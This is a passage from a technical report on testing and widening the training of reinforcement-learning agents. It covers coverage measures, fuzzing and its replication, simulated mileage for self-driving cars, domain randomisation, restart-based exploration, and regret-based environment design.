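An agent can score low because it can't do its task or because it is competently doing something else, and the score alone doesn't show which. The Amidar agent that stood still lacked skill, as did KataGo, which was playing for the right goal but misjudged the ring. The mouse that runs to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere navigates the maze well but goes to the wrong place, so improving its navigation wouldn't lead it to the cheese.

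Telling these cases apart often requires watching what the agent does. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 cases in which their driving agent broke CARLA's rule on red lights. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator did not. The rest were the detours around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which take a fair amount of skill. None of the 110 cases showed that the agent was unable to stop at a light.

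A more direct check is to give the agent a different incentive in the same situation. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving agent whose network receives the reward settings as an input, so that one network can drive cautiously or aggressively. Most failures of such well-trained agents are timeouts, in which the car keeps giving way or gets stuck in a standoff, and further self-play often repeats them. The method restores the simulator to a moment before the failure and lets the same network try again with different reward settings. A retry counts only if the car reaches its destination in time, without causing other vehicles to have new accidents or to crash sooner, and succeeds again with different random numbers. In the cases that passed, the network already had the skill to finish the trip but had not used it under its original settings.

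## How can coverage be measured?

The tests described so far revealed failures because researchers tried situations that training had rarely or never reached. Developers need a measure of coverage to judge how many such situations remain untried. Measures differ mainly in whether they count states, kinds of behaviour or combinations of settings, or estimate the share of expected use covered.

### Combinations of settings

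The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide the range of each setting into a few intervals, which turns the input space into a grid, and count the cells that contain at least one test. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that continuous settings must be divided this way before anyone can count combinations. Filling the grid is difficult because ten settings with three intervals each give 3^10 = 59,049 cells, and each test fills only one.

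Combinatorial coverage, or t-way coverage, is less demanding. It looks at every group of t settings and measures what share of their possible value combinations appear in at least one test. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so for t = 2 there are only

45 × 3² = 405

pairs of values to cover. One test contains 45 of these at once. Covering them all therefore takes at least nine tests, and 15 well-chosen ones are enough. Software testers call such a set a covering array. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) uses the same formula as an upper limit on the number of tests. For a fixed t, this limit grows as a power of the number of settings, which is far slower than the exponential growth of the full grid.

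Even tests drawn at random cover most pairs quickly, but the result looks very different for larger groups of settings:

| Settings considered together | Combinations of values | Expected share covered by 50 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 405 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3,240 | 85% |
| 4 | 17,010 | 46% |
| All 10 | 59,049 | 0.08% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these percentages for the same 50 tests.

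Pairwise coverage can reach 100% even when the tests miss a failure that depends on three settings. Suppose a car crashes only when the road is wet, a van hides the crossing and a pedestrian steps out. Four tests cover every pair of values: one with none of the three hazards, and one for each pair of hazards. The car passes all four, and pairwise coverage is 100%, but no test includes all three hazards.

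How much this matters depends on how many settings a typical failure involves. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide by the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two settings caused most of the software failures its researchers studied, and that almost none involved more than six. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites similar evidence but recommends adding random tests because a covering array can miss larger combinations.

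This evidence comes from ordinary software, where programmers write short conditions such as "altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2". A neural network has no such list of conditions, and its output can depend on all its inputs at once. For example, KataGo's weakness appeared only when many stones formed a ring and the opponent surrounded it. Failures in trained agents may well depend on more than six settings.

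Combinatorial coverage can reveal gaps without any simulation, because it requires only a list of the tests. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei applied it to 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had designed the tests carefully, but without combinations in mind. For 18% of the pairs of variables, the tests missed at least one combination of values.

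Some failures also depend on the order of events, which a list of starting settings leaves out. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) describes a version of t-way coverage that counts ordered sequences of t events instead.

### States the agent passes through

The settings don't determine where an agent goes, so testers can also count the states it visits. They divide each state variable into intervals, treat each combination of intervals as one abstract state, and count how many of these the agent has entered. This works well on a small map like the one in Racetrack, where such counts revealed poor exploration.

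Dividing each variable into intervals works less well when the state has many variables. Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, has four variables, so ten intervals each give 10,000 abstract states. A simulated humanoid with 47 variables would have far too many to visit. Many of these abstract states describe impossible postures, and nobody knows how many the humanoid can reach, so the percentage visited would mean little. Wider intervals reduce the count, but they may put a safe speed and a dangerous one in the same abstract state.

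Density models avoid the grid. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, used one to guide a fuzzer, a program that tests an agent by generating many inputs and making small changes to the promising ones. After each episode, their method estimates how familiar the sequence of states is:

d = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …

Here p(s) is high if earlier tests often visited states close to s, and p(s, s′) is high if they often visited pairs of consecutive states close to s and s′. Each fraction therefore measures how usual that step was in earlier tests. Both densities come from Gaussian mixture models, which here describe a cloud of points as a sum of ten bell-shaped clusters.

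If d is below 0.01, the episode counts as new. The fuzzer then keeps the episode's starting configuration for further changes and updates the mixture models so that similar episodes no longer count as new. It also keeps any changed configuration that lowers the agent's reward, because a falling reward often indicates a problem.

In a driving simulator, comparing a new episode directly with 1,000 earlier ones took 54 seconds. The density estimate took a quarter of a second, however many episodes came before. It measures how much an episode differs from earlier ones, but not how much of the simulator remains unexplored.

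### Kinds of behaviour

Testers can also group whole episodes by how they unfold. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding failures in three simulated tasks, giving each method 50 tests. It described each failure by a single record over time: the path of a parking car, the height of a humanoid's torso, or a car's distance from the middle of the road. A standard algorithm then sorted the records into k clusters of similar shape. A method's behaviour coverage was the number of clusters in which it had found at least one failure.

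The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and that choice can change the result. With two clusters, the algorithm might separate only cars that leave the road on the left from those that leave on the right, while 40 clusters could distinguish many kinds of bend. Xu and colleagues therefore tried every k from 2 to 40. On the road-driving task, when each method simply tested the configurations it ranked as riskiest, several methods covered more clusters than DreamTest at small k, but DreamTest covered the most at larger k. Reporting only one k could therefore have favored either DreamTest or the other methods.

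Measured coverage also depends on which variables are recorded. If only torso height is recorded, two humanoids that fall at the same speed look alike, even if one slipped and the other turned badly.

Counting behaviours prevents repeated failures from inflating the total. In one of the road-driving searches, a run produced 36.8 failures on average, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats of failures from training, and the rest fell into about one cluster. Varied configurations also don't guarantee varied behaviour. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) found that one method's crashes for a two-legged walker covered eight clusters of configurations on average but only two of behaviour.

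### The share of expected use

All of these measures can give a situation that arises once in a million trips the same weight as one that arises on every trip. A developer who cares about how often an agent will meet something untested can weight each kind of situation by its probability in use:

coverage = Σ q(k), summed over the kinds k that testing has sampled,

where q(k) is the probability that an episode in use will be of kind k.

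By number, a run of 300,000 episodes covers 26% of the thousand one-in-a-million hazards from earlier. The 740 it misses have a combined probability of only 0.00074, so if the run included all the ordinary situations, it covers 99.93% of expected use.

Both figures are correct. The higher one is relevant to how often the agent will face a hazard it has never practised. But the missing hazards barely lower it, which is a serious problem if each of them is deadly or if an opponent can cause one on purpose.

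A developer can estimate the missing share without knowing what is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the number of episodes. In this example, about 222 hazards appear exactly once, and 222 / 300,000 is 0.00074, which matches the true figure. The estimate works only if each kind of episode is as likely in testing as in use. Simulators often fail to meet this condition. The one for Tartu, for example, left out icy roads.

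### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Pang and colleagues tested whether coverage helps by running their fuzzer for 12 hours with and without the density model. The fuzzer found more crashes with the density model. One agent was a neural network based on ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. On that agent, the two versions did about equally well for the first four hours. After that, the version without the density model found almost nothing new, while the other found 37 more crashes.

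Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, tried to reproduce these results and mostly could not. They found serious bugs in the published code. In a navigation game, for example, the fuzzer stored the final state of each episode instead of the starting state, so later tests began from games that were already over. The code also lacked the version of the fuzzer without coverage for most tasks, so Mazouni and Gotlieb had to add it.

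They first repeated the original experiment on four tasks with the bugs fixed. The version without coverage found more failures on every task except the driving simulator CARLA. Skipping the density calculations left it more time for tests, but this was not the only reason, because it was ahead from the start on the other three tasks.

The researchers then rewrote both versions from the published description and ran them on seven tasks. Each version got 5,000 tests, so speed no longer gave either one an advantage. The version without coverage found at least as many failures as the other on every task, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. Both versions beat purely random testing on six of the seven tasks, so fuzzing itself was useful.

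The density model also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation is so slow that the extra calculations hardly matter. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of the model's settings, and none made the model worthwhile. Most values of d were either close to zero or extremely large, so the measure could do little more than separate familiar episodes from unfamiliar ones.

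The longer runs with the repaired code also favoured the version without coverage, so the replication is good evidence against this density model. The longer runs matter because 5,000 tests may be too few to show a benefit. Pang and colleagues ran about 160,000 tests on ACAS Xu, and the benefit appeared only after a third of the running time. Mazouni and Gotlieb say that other kinds of coverage guidance need further research. Xu and colleagues later ran both versions on a parking task and found 0.5 new failures per 50 tests with coverage and 0.7 without it, too few failures to tell the versions apart.

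A likely explanation is that most unfamiliar episodes are harmless. A walking robot can move in many new ways without falling, and a fuzzer that keeps all of these episodes has fewer tests left for those in which the robot nearly fell. Measures based on the activity of neurons in the agent's network have a similar problem. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of such measures, cites a finding that adding inputs that raise coverage does not necessarily make the network more robust.

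Some results are more favourable to coverage. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, place each new test in a large gap between earlier ones, and report less than half the testing effort of random testing. Their method also starts with difficult cases, such as a high initial speed, so the even spread may not explain the whole reduction. In ordinary software, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2014), in *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, found that t-way coverage and the number of settings each fault involves can both significantly affect how many faults a set of tests detects.

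Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage, because it reveals particular combinations that nobody has tried, whereas high coverage doesn't show that the combinations still untried are safe.

### Do simulated miles prove that a car is safe?

Companies that develop self-driving cars often report distance instead of coverage. Some American companies claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, argues that such figures mean nothing unless the company relates them to real driving and discloses the weather, road conditions and type of vehicle. He made this argument in an October 2026 interview with the Chinese news outlet Yicai (Xiao Yisi, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*).

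Sifakis's deeper objection is that engineers need a coverage criterion, a way to show that their tests have included every possible dangerous situation. He says that traditional software has a mature theory of such criteria and that self-driving cars have none, so nobody has a scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He advises Caocao, a Chinese company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, so he has a stake in how the industry proves safety.

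Raw mileage is a poor measure of coverage. If a simulator never generates ice, ten billion miles in it include no icy roads. Even for most ordinary software, no one can prove that tests have covered every danger. Kuhn and colleagues point out that tests can run through every path in a program and still leave many combinations of inputs untried.

The requirements in safety standards are weaker. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise without any part breaking, such as a camera misreading a scene. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is below a limit they have justified. The standard doesn't specify what percentage of scenarios testing must cover. Sifakis prefers China's compulsory rules and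 compliance tests to the American reliance on companies' own statistics. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027.

Mileage is much better evidence when the miles are driven on real roads, because real roads produce hazards at their true frequency, including hazards that nobody has thought to list. A crash rate can therefore be informative without any coverage criterion. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the robotaxi company Waymo for 22 million miles up to June 2024. Waymo's cars had 84% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, and 73% fewer that caused injuries, than human drivers in similar places.

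The miles in this defence are too few to show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. At Liu and Feng's figure of about 100 million miles per death, human drivers would have caused only about 0.2 deaths over that distance. The defence also applies to simulated miles only if the simulator produces hazards about as often as real roads do, which is why Sifakis wants companies to relate simulated miles to real ones.

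Testing chosen scenarios lets developers repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like, without waiting for it to occur. Sifakis favours a version of this. He counts about 15 driving manoeuvres, which engineers can check one at a time before moving on to combinations, which he acknowledges are harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 sequences of two and 3,375 sequences of three, even without varying the weather or traffic. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) argues that no single method can adequately cover a whole system, and recommends using several. Random simulation and real driving can reveal some of the dangers that developers did not know to include in their chosen scenarios.

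## How far do random settings and chosen starting states widen training?

Developers can widen an agent's training by hand even when they don't know which situations it will handle badly. They can draw the simulator's settings at random or begin some episodes partway through the task.

### Drawing the settings at random

Drawing the settings at random is called domain randomisation. The developer chooses a lower limit L and an upper limit H for each of d settings. Before an episode, the simulator draws every setting independently, with equal probability anywhere between its limits. The learning algorithm then raises the average return over these draws, as in ordinary training. The training distribution is therefore a box with d dimensions:

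Λ(θ) = U(θ₁; L₁, H₁) × U(θ₂; L₂, H₂) × … × U(θ_d; L_d, H_d)

where U is the uniform distribution between two limits.

*CrossBFM* (2026), on controllers for humanoid robots, lists the ranges it used. They include:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass added to the pelvis | −3 to 3 kg |
| Motor strength | 80% to 120% of normal |
| Friction under the feet | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Delay before the motors respond | 0 to 4 simulation steps |
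| Pushes, every 1 to 3 seconds | up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis |

A robot trained this way practises with weak motors and slippery floors, but nothing on the list changes the shape of the ground.

An early success of the method was in computer vision, not reinforcement learning. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table using only simulated images. They randomised the lights, the camera's position and the deliberately unrealistic patterns on every surface, and added up to ten distracting objects. They hoped the real world would be just one more variation to a network trained on so much variety. On real photographs, its average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up objects from a cluttered table.

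### Ranges that widen themselves

Choosing the limits by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this step at OpenAI. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Each range starts with zero width, at a value based on measurements of the real hand.
2. In some episodes, the algorithm picks one setting, fixes it at its lower or upper limit, and draws the others from their current ranges.
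3. It records how many goals the simulated hand achieves.
4. Once it has enough results for a limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outwards. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit back in.

The researchers compared this with fixed ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one target position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

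| Training | Average targets reached in simulation | Average targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the manually set ranges, which the team had tuned for an older version of the robot hand and simulator. An earlier policy trained with those ranges averaged 18.8 targets on the old equipment, but only 4.0 when the team reran it on the new equipment. This drop also supports automating the ranges, since manually tuned ones evidently go out of date.

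The ranges in the longest run were typically 3.6 times as wide as those in an early snapshot of the 14-day run, when the policy reached only 1.4 targets on the real hand. If 20 settings widen by that factor, the space of possible combinations becomes about 100 billion times larger. Training can't have sampled this larger space nearly as densely, so the policy must have generalised across it. Akkaya and colleagues think it used its memory to do this. A network that can't memorise a solution for every variation may instead learn to work out, during an episode, how the particular hand and object behave.

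### How many levels are enough?

Video games with computer-generated levels allow a more precise count of how many configurations an agent needs. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin. A number called a seed determines each level, and there are 2^32 seeds, or about 4.3 billion. The team trained agents on different numbers of levels, for 256 million steps each, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. They did the same with random mazes of 3 to 25 squares a side. The table shows the percentage of levels completed.

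| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| A new one every episode | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The CoinRun agent in the last row trained on about 2 million levels, or one in every 2,100 that the generator can produce, which was more than enough for it to do well on new levels. But the number needed varies a lot. Agents completed over 95% of new CoinRun levels after training on 4,000, but needed to train on 64,000 mazes to do the same on new mazes. The network also matters. A smaller one trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels completed only 87.6% of new ones.

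Other games gave similar results. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, and found that agents needed to train on up to 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order and moved on only when they succeeded. They got good at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. The Amidar agents, which always started from the same position, had the same problem.

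Developers can also get more variety out of the levels they have. Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on 500 CoinRun levels and sometimes replaced its chosen action with a random one. This improved its results on new levels more than any standard remedy for overfitting they tried, perhaps because it took the agent to unfamiliar parts of the same levels.

### Old dangers in new places

Even the best CoinRun agent failed on 1.7% of new levels, which would be unacceptable if each failure were a serious accident. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents with limited training would at least avoid dangers they had already met. The agents moved around a 5 by 5 grid with one goal and one square of lava. They gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for touching the lava. The researchers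 counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe.

Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids and although lava always looked the same and was always deadly. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks helped, because one network's mistake then mattered less. Adding another network that learned to recognise and block fatal moves also helped. With more than 100 training grids, however, this network reduced the number of new grids the agent solved, probably because it blocked some safe moves.

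The researchers then trained agents on 10 to 200 levels of a simplified CoinRun, where averaging five agents made little difference. In the grid, a fatal move puts the agent in the lava one step later, whereas in CoinRun the agent jumps, can't change course in the air, and lands in the lava about five steps later. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suspects that averaging also makes successive actions inconsistent. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, disagreement among them helped predict a fall one step ahead, but by then the character is usually in the air and can't steer away.

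### Uniform draws are not uniform in difficulty

Drawing every setting uniformly doesn't give an agent equal practice at easy and hard situations. Suppose a robot falls only when the friction is in the lowest tenth of its range and the load and motor delay are in the highest tenth of theirs. Uniform draws produce this combination, on average, once in 1,000 episodes. Widening the ranges can make such a combination even rarer, because it spreads the same number of episodes over a larger range of combinations.

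OpenAI's automatic method doesn't fully solve this problem. It tests one limit at a time, with the other settings drawn at random, and uses only the average result. Twenty settings have 40 limits, but there are 2^20 (about a million) combinations in which every setting is at one of its limits. A policy can pass the test at all 40 limits and still fail in many of these combinations.

CoinRun's game levels also vary widely in difficulty, according to Cobbe and colleagues, even though its generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability. This variation can help a beginner, which gets its first rewards on the easy levels. In many Procgen games, agents trained on larger sets of levels did better even on the levels they trained on, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to this progression from easy to hard. But uniform sampling keeps producing easy levels long after the agent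 has mastered them, so some methods choose configurations based on what the agent still gets wrong.

### When the ranges are too wide

Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose the fastest speed at which a robot can walk safely depends on the floor, and the robot can't sense which floor it is on. Its reward is its speed, or zero if it falls. If the safe speed varies uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s, the best choice is always to walk at 0.8 m/s, and the robot never falls. If the safe speed varies uniformly between 0.2 and 1.2 m/s, the best choice is 0.6 m/s. The robot then walks more slowly, even on good floors, and falls on 40% of floors. Its average reward is 0.36, but it would be 0.7 if the robot could sense the floor and adjust its speed. A policy with memory, like the one that controlled OpenAI's robot hand, can recover some of this loss.

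*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how closely a humanoid followed commands to walk forward at a given speed. The typical error was 0.35 m/s after training with narrow ranges, 0.20 with carefully tuned ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The paper attributes the larger error with wide ranges than with tuned ones to cautious behaviour. Wider ranges also made training slower when Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges. Ranges that grew gradually gave much faster progress than any of the fixed ones.

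For precise tasks, developers therefore often measure the robot before randomising anything. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that "Broader is not always better" and recommends randomising mainly what remains uncertain after measurement. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomising the physics was not enough until its developers improved the simulated motors. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues measured the friction and delay in a real robot arm's joints, then varied the simulated values around those measurements.

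Sometimes a failure on the real robot shows that the ranges were too narrow. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching humanoids to move like people, added uneven ground to its simulator because a real Unitree G1 robot kept its ankles too stiff. The uneven ground made the robot practise with its ankles at many more angles. It was added only after the midpoint of training, so that the robot could first learn the style of the movements on flat ground.

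### Starting partway through

Random settings don't help with the corridor of 20 pairs of doors. But a simulator can start an episode in the middle of the corridor, so the agent can train there without having to reach it first. Starting episodes there lowered the corridor's distribution mismatch coefficient earlier in this report.

If the developer doesn't know in advance which states lie along the way, the agent can collect them itself. Go-Explore, an algorithm that Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this:

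1. It keeps an archive of the states the agent has visited.
2. It picks a state that the agent has rarely seen.
3. It puts the simulator back in that state and explores from there.
4. It adds any new states to the archive and repeats the process.
5. At the end, it uses the best routes it has found as examples to train a policy that works from the normal start.

If every attempt in the corridor restarted from the furthest pair of doors reached, even an agent that picks doors at random would get through in about 21 attempts on average. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) note in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that Go-Explore far outperformed the best agents trained without restarts on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long and systematic exploration.

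Go-Explore looks for rarely seen states, whether or not the agent has trouble in them. Gros and colleagues developed RARE, the method behind the Racetrack result mentioned earlier, to concentrate on states where the policy could do better:

1. RARE starts each episode either from one of the task's normal starting states or from a state in its archive.
2. It trains on the episode and archives the states that look informative. These are unfamiliar states and states where the network's estimate of future reward changes unexpectedly from one step to the next.
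3. Every 10,000 episodes, it reduces the archive to a small set of varied states.
4. It runs the current policy many times from each of these states to see how well it does.
5. It estimates the regret for each state, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. Nobody knows the best possible result, so RARE uses the best result so far from nearby states. If there is none, it assumes that perfection is possible.
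6. It then starts more episodes from states with high regret. In a second version, it instead uses the data from those episodes more often to update the network.

Regret is more useful here than poor performance alone. On one Racetrack map, a narrow alley was risky even for a perfect driver, because the car sometimes failed to accelerate or brake as instructed. A version of RARE that favoured states with poor results spent too much of its training there.

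Go-Explore reached the goal with a probability of 0.65 on the map where ordinary deep Q-learning reached it with a probability of 0.5 and RARE with 0.74. RARE also did best on two of the three maps in the main comparison, and about as well as the others on the third. In a different task, with a door and moving obstacles, Go-Explore and RARE both found the goal, but ordinary deep Q-learning never did. The reported averages exclude training runs in which the agent never reached the goal, so they may make an unreliable method look better than it is.

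RARE needs few restart states but a lot of testing. On the largest of these maps, it kept 292 of 299,008 possible states. Estimating a success probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence can take nearly 400 episodes per state. One round of tests could therefore take more than 100,000 episodes, ten times as many as the training between rounds uses.

### Starting states chosen by design

Developers who know the general shape of a task can write a program to generate starting states. Yin and colleagues did this for a robot arm that inserts a peg, screws in a table leg or fits a drawer. The user specifies the object to move, where it should end up and the area in which the arm may work. The program then generates four kinds of starting state:

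- The object is on the table and the gripper is somewhere else in the work area.
- The gripper is right next to the object, either open or closed.
- The gripper is already holding the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its destination, with the gripper next to it.

Training draws from all four kinds throughout, and nobody tells the arm how to get from one kind to the next. It first learned to finish the task from states near the goal, then from states further and further away. In simulation, it completed the whole task in 90% to 95% of attempts. Rival methods, which learned from 100 demonstrations, made some progress when the object always started within a 2 cm square. They struggled when it could start anywhere in a 40 by 30 cm area, which is 300 times as large.

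Even with varied starting states, when fewer simulations ran in parallel, the arm made progress from states near the goal but not on the full task. The researchers also trained a version that used only camera images and tried it on a real arm, where it succeeded in 85% of attempts with the peg, 56% with the table leg and 15% with the drawer. In simulation, this version had fitted the drawer 84% of the time, so the reality gap, rather than a lack of practice, probably caused most of its failures with the real drawer.

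### What theory says restarts buy

Mhammedi and colleagues proved that an agent that can return to any state it has already visited can learn a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of episodes under two conditions. First, the value functions it considers must include the correct one, which gives the best achievable future reward for every state and action. Second, the task must have a low coverability coefficient C. This is the smallest number for which, at each step, some fixed distribution gives every pair of state and action at least 1/C of the highest probability any policy could give it. In the corridor, C is small because the agent could be in only a few places at each step.

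Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes in the guarantee grows as

H⁵ × C² × log|Q| / ε⁴

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |Q| is the number of value functions the agent considers, and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best return. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the result can apply to tasks with an enormous number of them. An example would be a robot whose camera faces a busy street. Almost every image is new, but only a few facts about the robot's surroundings affect what it should do.

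Restarts help when outcomes depend on chance, because the agent has to try an action several times in the same state and average the results to judge how good it is. In a very large simulator, it may never reach the same state twice without restarts, but with them it can return as many times as needed. Earlier guarantees for learning without restarts needed stronger assumptions about the value functions. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that the two conditions above are not enough without restarts.

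The guarantee has limited practical use because halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 16, and nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently. The paper also gives a more practical algorithm, but its guarantee needs stronger assumptions.

### When restarts fail

A chosen starting state may be physically impossible. If the gripper overlaps the object, for example, the simulator may throw them apart violently, and the arm learns from movements that could never happen. Yin and colleagues therefore check every proposed state for collisions, run the simulator for a few steps to let things settle, and discard the states that fail. Other states are possible but unreachable from any normal start. Practising in them may be a waste of time, but it can be worthwhile if something outside the training setup could put the agent there, such as a person handing over a half-finished game.

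Restarting only from visited states avoids both problems, but training can't go beyond what the agent has already found. Some simulators can't restore a saved state. RARE can then use a second policy to steer the agent back to the chosen state, which works only if that policy can reach it. Too many restarts can also make an agent forget how to begin the task, so RARE always reserves some training for the normal starting states.

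The hardest part is knowing which states matter. Mhammedi and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the agent must explore to learn which states are informative, but must know which are informative to explore efficiently. Yin and colleagues avoid it by using knowledge of the task, since moving an object nearly always involves reaching, touching, holding and placing it. The equivalent list for driving through a city is much less clear. RARE relies on the agent's own experience, so if no episode has come near a hazard, its archive contains no state from which to practise avoiding it.

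## Can training seek out the configurations an agent handles badly?

RARE restarts training from states where the agent's regret is high, but it can choose only among states that the agent has already visited. Other algorithms can choose whole configurations, including ones the agent has never seen, based on how the agent is doing. Dennis and colleagues named this approach unsupervised environment design. Developers specify which settings may vary, and the algorithm decides which combinations to train on as the agent improves.

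Dennis and colleagues treat the process as a game between two players. The student is the agent in training, which tries to get the highest return it can. The teacher is an algorithm that picks the configurations, and it is less obvious what it should aim for.

### Why the teacher aims for regret

The teacher could look for configurations in which the student's return is lowest. In the mouse's maze, the easiest way to do that is to wall in the cheese. The return is then zero whatever the mouse does, so the mouse learns nothing.

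Regret, the shortfall that RARE estimates for single states, avoids this problem. For a whole configuration, it is

Regret(π; θ) = V(π*; θ) − V(π; θ)

where π* is the best policy for configuration θ and π is the student's. With the returns from the mouse's maze, it works out as follows:

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese 20 steps away, mouse never arrives | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
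| Cheese 20 steps away, mouse takes 100 steps | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Cheese 20 steps away, mouse takes the shortest path | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

A teacher that seeks low returns can't distinguish an unsolvable maze from one that the mouse merely fails to solve. A teacher that maximises regret gets no reward for choosing unsolvable mazes or ones the mouse has mastered. Domain randomisation also fits this framework, with a teacher that takes no account of the student's performance.

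### What the game guarantees

The student tries to minimise the largest regret that the teacher can find:

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π; θ)

The game is in a Nash equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. The student's worst-case regret is then as low as any policy can make it. Dennis and colleagues proved that a policy with this property succeeds in every configuration where success is possible, under three conditions:

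- Every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the worst success earns more than the best failure.
- The returns of successes differ from each other by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and so do the returns of failures.
- Some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof starts with a policy that fails in a solvable configuration. Its regret there is at least as large as the gap. The policy in the third condition has a regret smaller than the gap in every configuration, because it never does worse than the worst success in a solvable configuration or the worst failure in an unsolvable one. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded therefore can't have the lowest worst-case regret.

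The mouse's maze meets the second condition. Successes earn between 0.88 and 1 and failures earn 0, so even the slowest success beats a failure by 0.88, while successes differ from each other by at most 0.12. Another common maze benchmark in this field does not meet the condition. According to Mead and colleagues, it gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × T/T_max for reaching the goal in T steps, so a success at the last moment earns 0.1 and a quick one earns almost 1. A policy could therefore give up on the longest mazes, where little reward is available, and still have a lower worst-case regret than one that solves every maze slowly.

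The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, which nobody can promise for neural networks, and that the teacher uses the true regret. Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for each configuration. A program can find that policy in a simple maze by computing the shortest path, but this is not possible in most simulators. Practical methods differ mainly in how they estimate regret.

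### A second agent as the yardstick

The first method, PAIRED, comes from Dennis and colleagues and estimates regret with a second student. They call the agent they want to train the protagonist and the other one the antagonist. One round works like this:

1. A neural network, the generator, proposes a configuration.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
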